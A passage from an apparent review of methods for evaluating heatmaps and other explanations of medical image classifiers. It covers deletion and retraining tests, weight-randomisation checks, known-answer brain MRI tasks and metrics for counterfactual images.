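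Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. In one of their examples, a convolutional network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle after random patches were blacked out, apparently because of the pattern of squares. They also ran a version of the deletion test on four sets of LIME explanations for a convolutional network. One set came from the network itself, one from a copy trained with a different random start, one from another type of network, and one was random. Deleting the pixels highlighted by each set changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not tell a real explanation from a random one.

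Removing pixels at random can hurt a classifier's performance more than removing them in the heatmap's order. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that scattered holes form a pattern of their own, which may mislead the classifier further. A heatmap is therefore not necessarily bad if blacking out pixels in its order hurts performance less than blacking them out at random.

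The same thing happens with medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan on which a classifier correctly found a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" on other scans too. In a deletion test, a bias like this would make any heatmap for a tumour look more faithful than it is, because confidence in "tumour" would fall whatever the software removed, and would make any heatmap for a healthy scan look less faithful.

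There may be no neutral colour to replace the removed pixels with. Air is dark on an X-ray, and Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that a pneumothorax can appear as a missing lung boundary or missing contrast. Blacking out part of a lung could therefore add a sign of the disease. They tried three fills in deletion tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and pressure recordings from the oesophagus: the average of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy images. The results changed with the fill, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one.

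Geiger and colleagues also took an ordinary heatmap and erased everything outside the experts' outline of the disease. They expected this edited map to score very well on the deletion test, but it was not consistently among the best. Either the classifier had used information outside the outline or the altered images had confused it, and their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. They decided not to use removal tests to measure how medically meaningful a heatmap is.

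That decision is sensible for their purpose, but the result is not clear evidence against deletion as a test of faithfulness. If a classifier relies on a chest tube, a heatmap confined to the pneumothorax should do badly on the test. The stronger objection is that the result depends on how the deleted pixels are filled, since choosing another shade of grey does not change what the classifier relied on in the original image.

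### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, software removes the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels from every training and test image. Researchers then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because these images contain the fill colour, it is no longer outside the network's training data. Lower accuracy means that the pixels the method ranked highest contained more useful information.

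Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random order on this test, and often did worse. Two other methods, which combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, did far better. Hooker and colleagues also tried artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs carried any information. Even the worst possible ranking of the inputs seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative inputs were removed.

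ROAR requires a lot of computation. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 rounds of training. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR only for a collection of tiny photographs, because ImageNet would have required too many rounds. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR shows how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, more than how well it explains one particular network. For example, heatmaps for the classifier that relies on chest tubes may correctly highlight the tubes. Once the software has removed them, the new network may learn to recognise the edge of the lung instead and remain accurate, so ROAR would give a faithful heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge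 that duplicated information can delay the drop in accuracy, and they test several levels of removal partly for this reason, but this helps only if the software eventually removes the duplicates as well.

### Filling the gap realistically

The shape and position of the removed region can also reveal the correct label. If a heatmap always highlights the diseased lung, a retrained network can learn which lung is diseased from where the pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the outlines of the removed regions named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the full photographs.

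An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), tries to hide where pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the smooth filling.

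When the software filled removed pixels with a constant colour, the ranking of eight explanation methods from removing the most important pixels first had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the ranking from removing the least important first. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84, when the most important pixels went first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

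However, the filling is only roughly realistic. Averaging neighbouring pixels may replace a small nodule with believable lung tissue, but it fills a large gap with a smooth patch that no scanner would produce. Rong and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs, where fine tissue texture is not an issue. A generative model could produce a more convincing fill but, like the one in *PRISM*, it may add its own associations.

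Neither repair prevents scores from being improved by blurring the finished heatmap. Blurring can't add any information about the classifier, since the blurring software doesn't use it. Yet when Song and colleagues applied two filters of this kind, the scores improved in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR, and in 76 and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each heatmap's smoothness next to its score.

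### Masking inside a transformer

A vision transformer allows cleaner removal because it takes in the image as separate patches. Software can block the attention to chosen patches, which is called attention masking, or drop them before they enter the network, so the network never receives a substitute colour. Jain and colleagues repeated their test of four explanations on a transformer with dropped patches. Dropping the patches chosen by the network's own explanation changed its predictions fastest. The copy's explanation came second, and the random one had little effect.

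Convolutional networks can't use this fix, because their filters slide across a complete grid of pixels. Many medical classifiers are convolutional, including most of those discussed so far. Even in transformers, masking may not remove all of the bias, because a transformer trained on complete images still has to process a partial one.

Sridhar and colleagues often got better results on medical images, text and tables by adding a small correction to the classifier's final scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. Fitting the correction takes seconds and doesn't change the network. However, it requires access to the raw scores, and the test then applies to the corrected classifier rather than the one used in the clinic. Tests that randomise the network's weights avoid the problem of filling in removed pixels, because they leave the image intact.

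### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show most clearly how much these choices matter in practice. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each of a single breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a transformer on 792 samples, used 114 for validation and kept 116 for testing, with no patient in more than one group. The transformer reads a scan as a series of slices and then combines them.

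The team compared seven explanation methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout display the network's attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients, while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with feature maps. The software removed patches in steps of 5% and in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, giving them the darkest value in the scan, or masking them in the attention. The black and white values were beyond any in the test scans. The table shows the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for four of the methods, averaged over the three classes.

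| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random order scored 0.355, and their 95% intervals overlap. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. Almost all of the change was in the random baseline, so a paper that reported only Grad-CAM's score would have looked equally good with either kind of removal.

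The random-order score of 0.355 is close to the 0.33 that a network giving the same output for every image would average over three classes. A few black patches in arbitrary places were apparently enough to bring the network near that level. Patches filled with the darkest value in the scan would probably look just as black on a screen, but they did much less damage, with a random-order score of 0.476.

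In Poolpol and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores under all four kinds of patch removal, and the gaps between them were small. The biggest difference between the kinds of removal was how clearly any method beat random order. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the software removes patches.

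With attention masking, insertion gave similar results: 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for random order. Over the first 30% of patches, Gradient Attention Rollout had a slightly better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), though again the intervals overlap. Insertion and deletion do not always agree, and *EvalAttAI* found that methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

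### Maps for one class and maps for all

Deletion tracks the model's confidence in a single class, such as "malignant", as the highlighted pixels are removed. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout are class-agnostic: they make one map for the whole scan and can't separate evidence for "malignant" from evidence for "benign". A direct comparison therefore favours Grad-CAM.

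To remove the advantage of class information, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. They counted negative gradients as positive to keep evidence against a class. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, well behind Last-layer Attention at 0.407 and Attention Rollout at 0.413. Gradient Attention Rollout's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Much of the apparent advantage of these two methods thus came from information about the class.

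Some of Grad-CAM's decline may be due to the averaging, which the team does not claim is the best way to combine the maps. The result still helps rule out the possibility that Grad-CAM beat random order only because its highlights are broad. Blurring alone can raise a score in retraining tests, but the class-agnostic Grad-CAM maps were also spread out, and their interval overlaps with that of random order.

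A radiologist who sees the output "malignant" wants to know what counted towards that label, so information about the class is hardly an unfair advantage in the clinic. The class-specific score is closer to what the radiologist needs, while separate comparisons help show why one method beats another.

The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test samples correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this matters little, because an explanation should reflect what the network does, however accurate it is. That is true of faithfulness as a concept, but a weak classifier is probably less confident at the start, which leaves less room for good and bad heatmaps to score differently. It may also rely on faint, scattered cues where a better one would use the lesion. The ranking of methods could well change with a stronger network.

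### What a good score tells a clinician

Suppose a company removes pixels by attention masking and reports that its heatmaps have a deletion score of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for removing pixels in random order. A clinician can conclude that the highlighted areas generally affect the model's output more than other areas do.

The figure is an average, though, so the heatmap for any one patient may still be bad. A good score also doesn't identify a single correct heatmap. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had almost the same average scores but produced noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion. A clinician couldn't use those scores to choose between the two maps.

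A mediocre score is also hard to interpret. If a patient has fluid around both lungs and the classifier can detect it from either side alone, its confidence will stay high until the software has covered both. Even a perfect heatmap would then have a large area under its deletion curve.

The company's choices also affect the figure. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn that developers can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the result they want. They list the fill and the order of removal among the settings that influence faithfulness scores. A buyer should therefore ask which fill the company used and what score it got from removing pixels in random order with the same fill.

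Even a trustworthy score doesn't measure whether the highlighted area is medically relevant. If the classifier relies on chest tubes, a heatmap over the tube should score very well on the deletion test, but the radiologist still has to decide how useful the output is for a patient who has already been treated.

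## Randomised weights, repeated runs and known answers

The score from a removal test depends on what replaces the removed part of the image. Other tests avoid this problem because they remove nothing. Researchers can scramble the network's weights and check that the heatmap changes, or retrain the network and check that the heatmap stays much the same. They can also train a network on a task where they already know which part of the image contains the answer, and check that the heatmap highlights that part.

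### Scrambling the weights

An edge detector is a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier or training data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks much like some popular heatmaps. A convincing heatmap might therefore show little more than the outlines of the image, so the researchers designed a test to check for this.

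The test starts from a trained network and its heatmap for one image. Software replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputes the heatmap. It then does the same to each earlier layer in turn, until nothing the network learned is left. If the heatmap still looks the same, it can't reflect what the network learned. In a companion test, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network, which can only memorise the arbitrary answers. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the heatmaps would explain nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

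Grad-CAM passed, and so did plain gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards the negative ones at each layer, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too.

### Putting a number on similarity

Both this test and the consistency tests need a measure of how similar two heatmaps are. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by importance and compares the rankings. It gives 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers can also threshold both maps and calculate the IoU of the highlighted regions, although the result depends on the threshold, as it does when a heatmap is compared with a radiologist's outline.

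The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch. For a patch in maps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the average value in the patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. If two patches have the same average, variances of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.01, the first factor is 1 and the second is about 0.25.

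Whether a method passes a randomisation test can depend on the measure used. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a network that had classified a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible in this method's heatmap. The rank correlation between the heatmaps from before and after stayed high when they ignored the sign of each pixel's value, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept it. The heatmap no longer showed which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

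Defenders of Integrated Gradients have argued that it passes the weight-randomisation test if the signs of its attributions are kept. That is a fair reply for a developer who works with the raw numbers, but a radiologist who sees a single-colour overlay gets the version without signs, which fails the test.

### Objections to the test

Some failures may be due to the images. Adebayo and colleagues did part of their work with images of handwritten digits, which contain nothing but the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so its heatmap could resemble a correct heatmap for the trained network.

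Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the heatmaps from a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one, they paired small photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It had failed in 2018 but passed here, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a heatmap must depend on the model, but doubt that the test is strict enough to separate the methods in common use. Chest X-rays probably fall between the digits and the paired photographs, because every film has ribs and lungs that any network will respond to, but most of what it shows has no bearing on the finding.

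*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the more damaging objection that random noise gets almost the best possible score. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance near zero, so the second factor of the SSIM is tiny. Noise therefore improves a method's score when researchers randomise the weights, much as blurring does in the retraining tests. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why plain gradients do so well. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions instead of randomising the weights, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, as did several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

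Scrambling also leaves part of the network's processing intact. The layers nearest the image stay unchanged for most of the test. If they don't respond to a patch of the image, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that patch dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. If some units in a layer respond at least ten times as strongly as an equal number of others, a formula from Binder and colleagues gives the weaker units only about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger ones to a randomly weighted unit above them.

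Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, and the scores for 1,000 classes afterwards were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful heatmap should therefore change little, but the test would penalise it for that.

These arguments about what scrambling leaves behind are weaker once every layer is random, though the problem with noise remains. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether scrambling affects the heatmap, not to rank the methods that pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further and presents low similarity after scrambling as a sign that its heatmaps show which parts of the image the model uses, but noise would also have produced low similarity.

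### Repeating the explanation

A consistency test makes a change that should leave a good heatmap the same. The smallest such change is to the image, such as a little added noise or a slight rotation. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe the principle, continuity, as similar explanations for similar images. Researchers have to rotate a heatmap back before comparing it, and they should exclude images for which the classifier's output changed, since the explanation should change too.

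A larger change is to train the same kind of network again with a different random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of its training images. The largest is to use a different architecture. A low score is hard to interpret here because equally accurate networks may rely on different cues.

A high consistency score is also hard to interpret, because a method that gave every patient the same heatmap would score a perfect 1. Its maps would also have a similarity of 1 before and after researchers scrambled the weights, which is the worst possible result on that test. The two tests are therefore much more informative together. Even if a method's maps do change with the weights, researchers should compare its consistency with the similarity of its maps for different patients. If two training runs' maps for the same patient are no more alike than one run's maps for two different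 patients, the consistency has little to do with the patient. Consistency may still be worth measuring, as researchers reported in 2026 that stability across training runs tracks clinical evidence.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues combined these tests with a test of localisation. They used two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays with outlines of any pneumothorax and one of 14,863 with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on each collection, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, which reached AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

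The eight methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

The team measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotation that is highlighted. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Each method had to beat a single map, used for every patient, that averaged all the annotations in the training and validation sets. A harder standard was a network trained on the annotations (U-Net for the outlines and RetinaNet for the boxes).

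To test randomisation, they scrambled all the network's weights and calculated the SSIM between the old and new maps. A method passed if this fell below the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of its maps for the trained network, meaning that scrambling changed the map more than switching to another image did on average. To test repeatability, they compared maps from two training runs of InceptionV3, and to test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. The lower standard for both tests was an SSIM of 0.5, and the higher was the agreement between two separately trained U-Nets or RetinaNets. The table shows how many of the eight methods met each standard.

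| Standard | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation: better than the average annotation | 1 | 1 |
| Localisation: better than a network trained on annotations | 0 | 0 |
| Randomisation: map changes enough | 3 | 6 |
| Repeatability: SSIM above 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Repeatability: better than networks trained on annotations | 0 | 1 |
| Reproducibility: SSIM above 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Reproducibility: better than networks trained on annotations | 0 | 0 |

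XRAI was the only method that beat the average annotation. For pneumothorax, it scored 0.224, compared with 0.142 for the average annotation and 0.404 for U-Net. It also had the highest repeatability and reproducibility, but it failed the randomisation test on both collections. No method met even the lower standards for all four criteria.

The SSIM values for XRAI show why consistency alone can mislead. For pneumothorax, its maps from two training runs scored 0.643, barely above the 0.631 for random pairs of its maps for different X-rays. Its maps from the trained network and the fully scrambled network scored 0.814, so the trained network's maps were more similar to those from a network that had learned nothing than to those from a second trained network. For pneumonia, two training runs scored 0.836, well above the 0.646 for different X-rays, so some of that consistency seems to depend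 on the image.

These figures also make 0.5 look too lenient a standard. Guided Grad-CAM met it for pneumothorax, but even its maps for different X-rays scored 0.627. The higher standard is too strict. A pneumothorax fills little of the film, so most of a U-Net's output is probably blank, and two blank patches have an SSIM of 1. This may account for much of the 0.976 that the two U-Nets scored.

Some methods passed or failed by narrow margins, so a reported "pass" means little without the limit and the margin. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test with an SSIM of 0.430 against a limit of 0.435, while plain gradients failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed on both collections, but only after the software had randomised the last layer.

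The localisation results share the weakness of other overlap scores, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. A heatmap could score badly even if it correctly highlighted a chest tube that the model had relied on. Researchers can't tell a bad explanation from a correct explanation of a bad model unless they know what the model used.

### Building a task around a known region

In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) began by training a network to estimate people's age from brain MRI scans and comparing its heatmaps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. The ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain) contributed more to the estimate in the patients according to LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, but less according to SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and a method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Nobody could tell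 by looking which methods were right.

To find out which methods to trust, Siegel and colleagues built tasks with known answers from the scans of 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. They changed what the network had to predict and did not alter the scans. Earlier researchers had often inserted artificial lesions into scans, which may turn the task into spotting the alteration.

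They started from ten standard measurements, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. A network could guess this volume without looking at the hippocampus, because people with large brains tend to have large hippocampi and shrinkage with age affects many regions together. The team therefore took other brain measurements, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets on its surface, and left out any that described the target region. From these they calculated principal components, which are combinations that capture the main patterns of shared variation. They then fitted the target measurement to the first k components and kept only the remainder:

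corrected measurement = raw measurement − (b₀ + b₁PC₁ + … + b_kPC_k)

The researchers chose k, which ranged from 15 to 425, by examining maps of the points in the scan that correlated with the corrected measurement. For the brightness of the right pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, the share of significantly correlated points that lay inside the target area rose from 15% to 100%. For two measurements of cortical thickness, the share reached only 60% and 52%.

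As their main check, Siegel and colleagues blanked out the target region and trained new networks on the blanked scans. Because the networks were retrained, as in ROAR, a drop in performance can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. Performance was measured by R², the share of the variation between people that a network can predict. After blanking, R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum, from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, but it was still 0.31 for the brain stem.

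It is less certain how precisely this locates the signal, because the team also blanked a margin around each region, and the paper gives its width as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If the margin was 20 mm, the experiment shows only that the information lies within 20 mm of the region.

### Which methods found the region

The team ranked all brain regions by how strongly each heatmap highlighted them, and counted a success if the target was among the top three. They counted a false highlight if any point more than 2 cm from the target was brighter than 99% of the area within 2 cm of it. The table gives the share of scans for eight of the targets. LRP has a range because the team tried four versions of its rules.

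| Target | Grad-CAM, target in top three | SmoothGrad, target in top three | LRP, false highlight | SmoothGrad, false highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
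| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

In the table, Grad-CAM works for some targets and is useless for others, although Siegel and colleagues write that it "consistently failed". A clinician would have no way to tell which case applied. Grad-CAM's coarse grid doesn't fully explain the failures, because maps from an earlier layer with a finer grid did better for the hippocampus (0.65) but much worse for the caudate (0.08), and still never found the putamen.

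LRP produced sharper maps but with widespread false highlights, often around the ventricles and brain stem, where the scan has strong contrast. The team suspects these came from rules that developers had tuned to trace the edges of objects in photographs. The simplest version of LRP, which is the same as multiplying gradients by pixel values, did well. SmoothGrad was the most accurate overall, and the team found a similar pattern when it repeated the work with a DenseNet.

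### Suppressor variables

Siegel and colleagues argue that, with a corrected measurement, any highlight outside the target must be a mistake by the explanation method. Their supplement gives a reason to doubt this, taken from a 2022 paper by Wilming and colleagues. A model may use a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the answer by itself but helps the model interpret something that does.

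Suppose, for example, that a classifier calls a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 15 cm wide is enlarged in a chest 28 cm wide but normal in one 32 cm wide. If chests are equally wide in people with and without enlarged hearts, chest width alone predicts nothing, but the classifier still needs it. A faithful heatmap would therefore highlight the ribs at both sides of the chest, where there is no disease. The ribs differ from a shortcut such as the chest tube, which does predict the label.

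Correcting the brain measurements creates suppressors. The corrected volume of the hippocampus is the difference between its actual volume and the volume expected from the rest of the brain. To predict the corrected volume, a network has to assess both the hippocampus and the rest of the brain, so some highlights outside the hippocampus could be correct.

Blanking out the target doesn't rule out that the network also used the surroundings. Chest width predicts nothing once the heart is missing, and the rest of the brain should predict nothing about the corrected volume once the hippocampus is missing, so R² would fall to zero either way. The experiment shows that the region is necessary for the prediction, but not that it is sufficient. Blanking everything else would be a better test of sufficiency.

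The case against LRP is weaker as a result. Ventricles grow as the brain shrinks with age, so a network could well use them to estimate what size the hippocampus should be. The case against Grad-CAM is stronger because the method missed regions that the networks needed. Suppressors might lower the target's rank on some scans, but they hardly explain why the putamen was almost never in the top three.

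SmoothGrad's success is also open to question. If the networks did rely on the rest of the brain, a faithful map should show it, yet SmoothGrad scored well for maps that didn't. Those maps could still be accurate if the influence was spread so thinly that no other region stood out.

Siegel and colleagues reply that suppressors are a technical matter, and that in medicine an explanation should prioritise regions directly related to the target. Many radiologists would probably agree, since they want to find the disease. But this makes the "correct" answer depend partly on plausibility. It also overlooks developers, who need an explanation to show the ribs if they want to know why a classifier fails on patients with unusually wide chests.

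### From constructed tasks to real disease

Corrected measurements are different from diseases, so Siegel and colleagues tried to move from one to the other in stages. They first invented two diseases, each defined by a high value for one corrected measurement and a low value for another. The networks classified 83% and 80% of participants correctly, only a modest improvement on the roughly 75% they would have got by calling everyone healthy.

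The next task used real damage in the form of white matter lesions, which are associated with stroke and dementia. A network predicted the volume of each participant's lesions with an R² of 0.93. Software had outlined the lesions on each scan, and SmoothGrad matched the outlines best, though its maps for single patients were less sharp than for the simpler targets. For brain age, there is no known answer for which regions a map should highlight, so the team compared the highlighted regions with 17 that earlier research had linked to ageing. SmoothGrad overlapped well with these, which suggests that its maps are plausible but doesn't show that they are correct.

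The lesion task is the closest to clinical work, but its target is still the lesions. A network trained to diagnose dementia could use lesions, shrinkage or differences between scanners, and nobody would know how much it relied on each. Siegel and colleagues removed such confounding factors, but ordinary clinical data contain them.

Results may not carry over between types of image either. On 7,769 everyday photographs with outlined objects, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that developers had fitted LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs. This may be right, but part of the reversal could also come from a difference in scoring. The brain tasks had a verified source of information, so their scores measured faithfulness. The photographs had only an outline of the object, and a classifier may also use the background, so their scores measured plausibility.

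Earlier medical studies also disagree with the brain results. Arun and colleagues found that SmoothGrad failed every standard for pneumothorax, and Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods on breast MRI scans. Differences in how the maps were processed may explain some of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues smoothed every map and kept only its highest values, which should help a noisy method like SmoothGrad, whereas Arun and colleagues calculated SSIM from the raw maps. The networks also differed, and the brain study did not include transformers.

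A failure on a constructed task is easier to generalise from than a success. If Grad-CAM can't find the putamen when the network needs it, researchers have little reason to trust its maps from similar networks and scans when the answer is unknown. SmoothGrad's success shows that it can find a single region or a set of bright lesions in a brain scan, but not that it can find a faint nodule behind a rib. Researchers would need to build known-answer tasks for each kind of image, as a team at the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to do with synthetic mammograms.

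## Measures for counterfactuals, similar cases, concepts and written rationales

Overlap scores, deletion curves and scrambling tests need a map with a value for every pixel. Counterfactual images, similar cases, lists of concepts and written rationales do not provide one. Researchers therefore measure other things, such as whether altering the image changes the classifier's output, or whether altering a model's stated reason changes its answer.

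### Counterfactual images

Any classifier will change its output if the software swaps in a different patient's scan, so a counterfactual has to change the output while changing little else. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, combine the two requirements. They count an altered image x′ as a success if

N(x′) ≠ N(x) and d(x, x′) < t

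where N gives the classifier's label, d measures the distance between the two images and t is a chosen limit.

Their own method does not use an image generator. For a scan that the classifier calls healthy, it finds the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased and identifies the pixels that led to that label. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until the label changes. On 560 brain MRI images, the better version succeeded 85% of the time with an SSIM-based distance limit of 0.2. A rival method that used a generative network also changed most of the labels, but each of its brain images differed from the original, pixel by pixel, at least as much as 99% of image pairs in the dataset differ from each other.

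Which method performs best can depend on the limit. On 277 photographs of skin lesions, the new method performed best at strict limits. At loose limits, the generative methods did better, as did a crude method that pasted in part of another photograph and sometimes replaced the whole lesion.

Kelly and colleagues argue that a counterfactual for auditing a classifier needn't look realistic, because an auditor wants to know if even a small smudge changes the answer from "healthy" to "tumour". Working without a generator also avoids the associations that a generator can add. These are good arguments for developers, but neural networks sometimes change their answers after changes too faint for a person to see. Such a change would score as an excellent counterfactual under the distance formula, though a radiologist would learn nothing from it. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians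 find their images useful.

Researchers usually measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a neural network extracts from a set of generated images with those from a set of real ones. Lower scores are better. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) erased lesions from mammograms and used a generator to fill the gaps with healthy tissue. The FID was 10.1 for whole images and 37.7 for the edited patches alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the whole-image score was bound to look good because most of each mammogram was unedited.

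Garcia and colleagues also asked a radiologist with over 35 years of experience to rate 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Even the real ones often got only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, partly because of flaws in the original dataset. Without the real images for comparison, the slightly lower ratings of the edited ones would have looked much worse. In a second test with six radiologists, the edits were less convincing when the erased lesion was large. Edits to microscope images of tissue can also break biological rules, such as how a cell nucleus is normally shaped, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) advises that experts review them.

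### Changing the disease and nothing else

A counterfactual image that removes a pneumothorax should not change the heart, the ribs or the patient's apparent age. When experts have outlined the disease, Geiger and colleagues divide the average change per pixel inside the outline by the average outside it. Other researchers train separate classifiers to detect unwanted changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard way of strengthening an edit to the finding on a chest X-ray also changed the patient's apparent race and sex.

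*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses a single score, √(a × f), where a is accuracy on the disease and f is retention of other features. An editor with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for retention would get 0.6. Readers can't tell from the score which of the two was low, or whether the same images failed on both.

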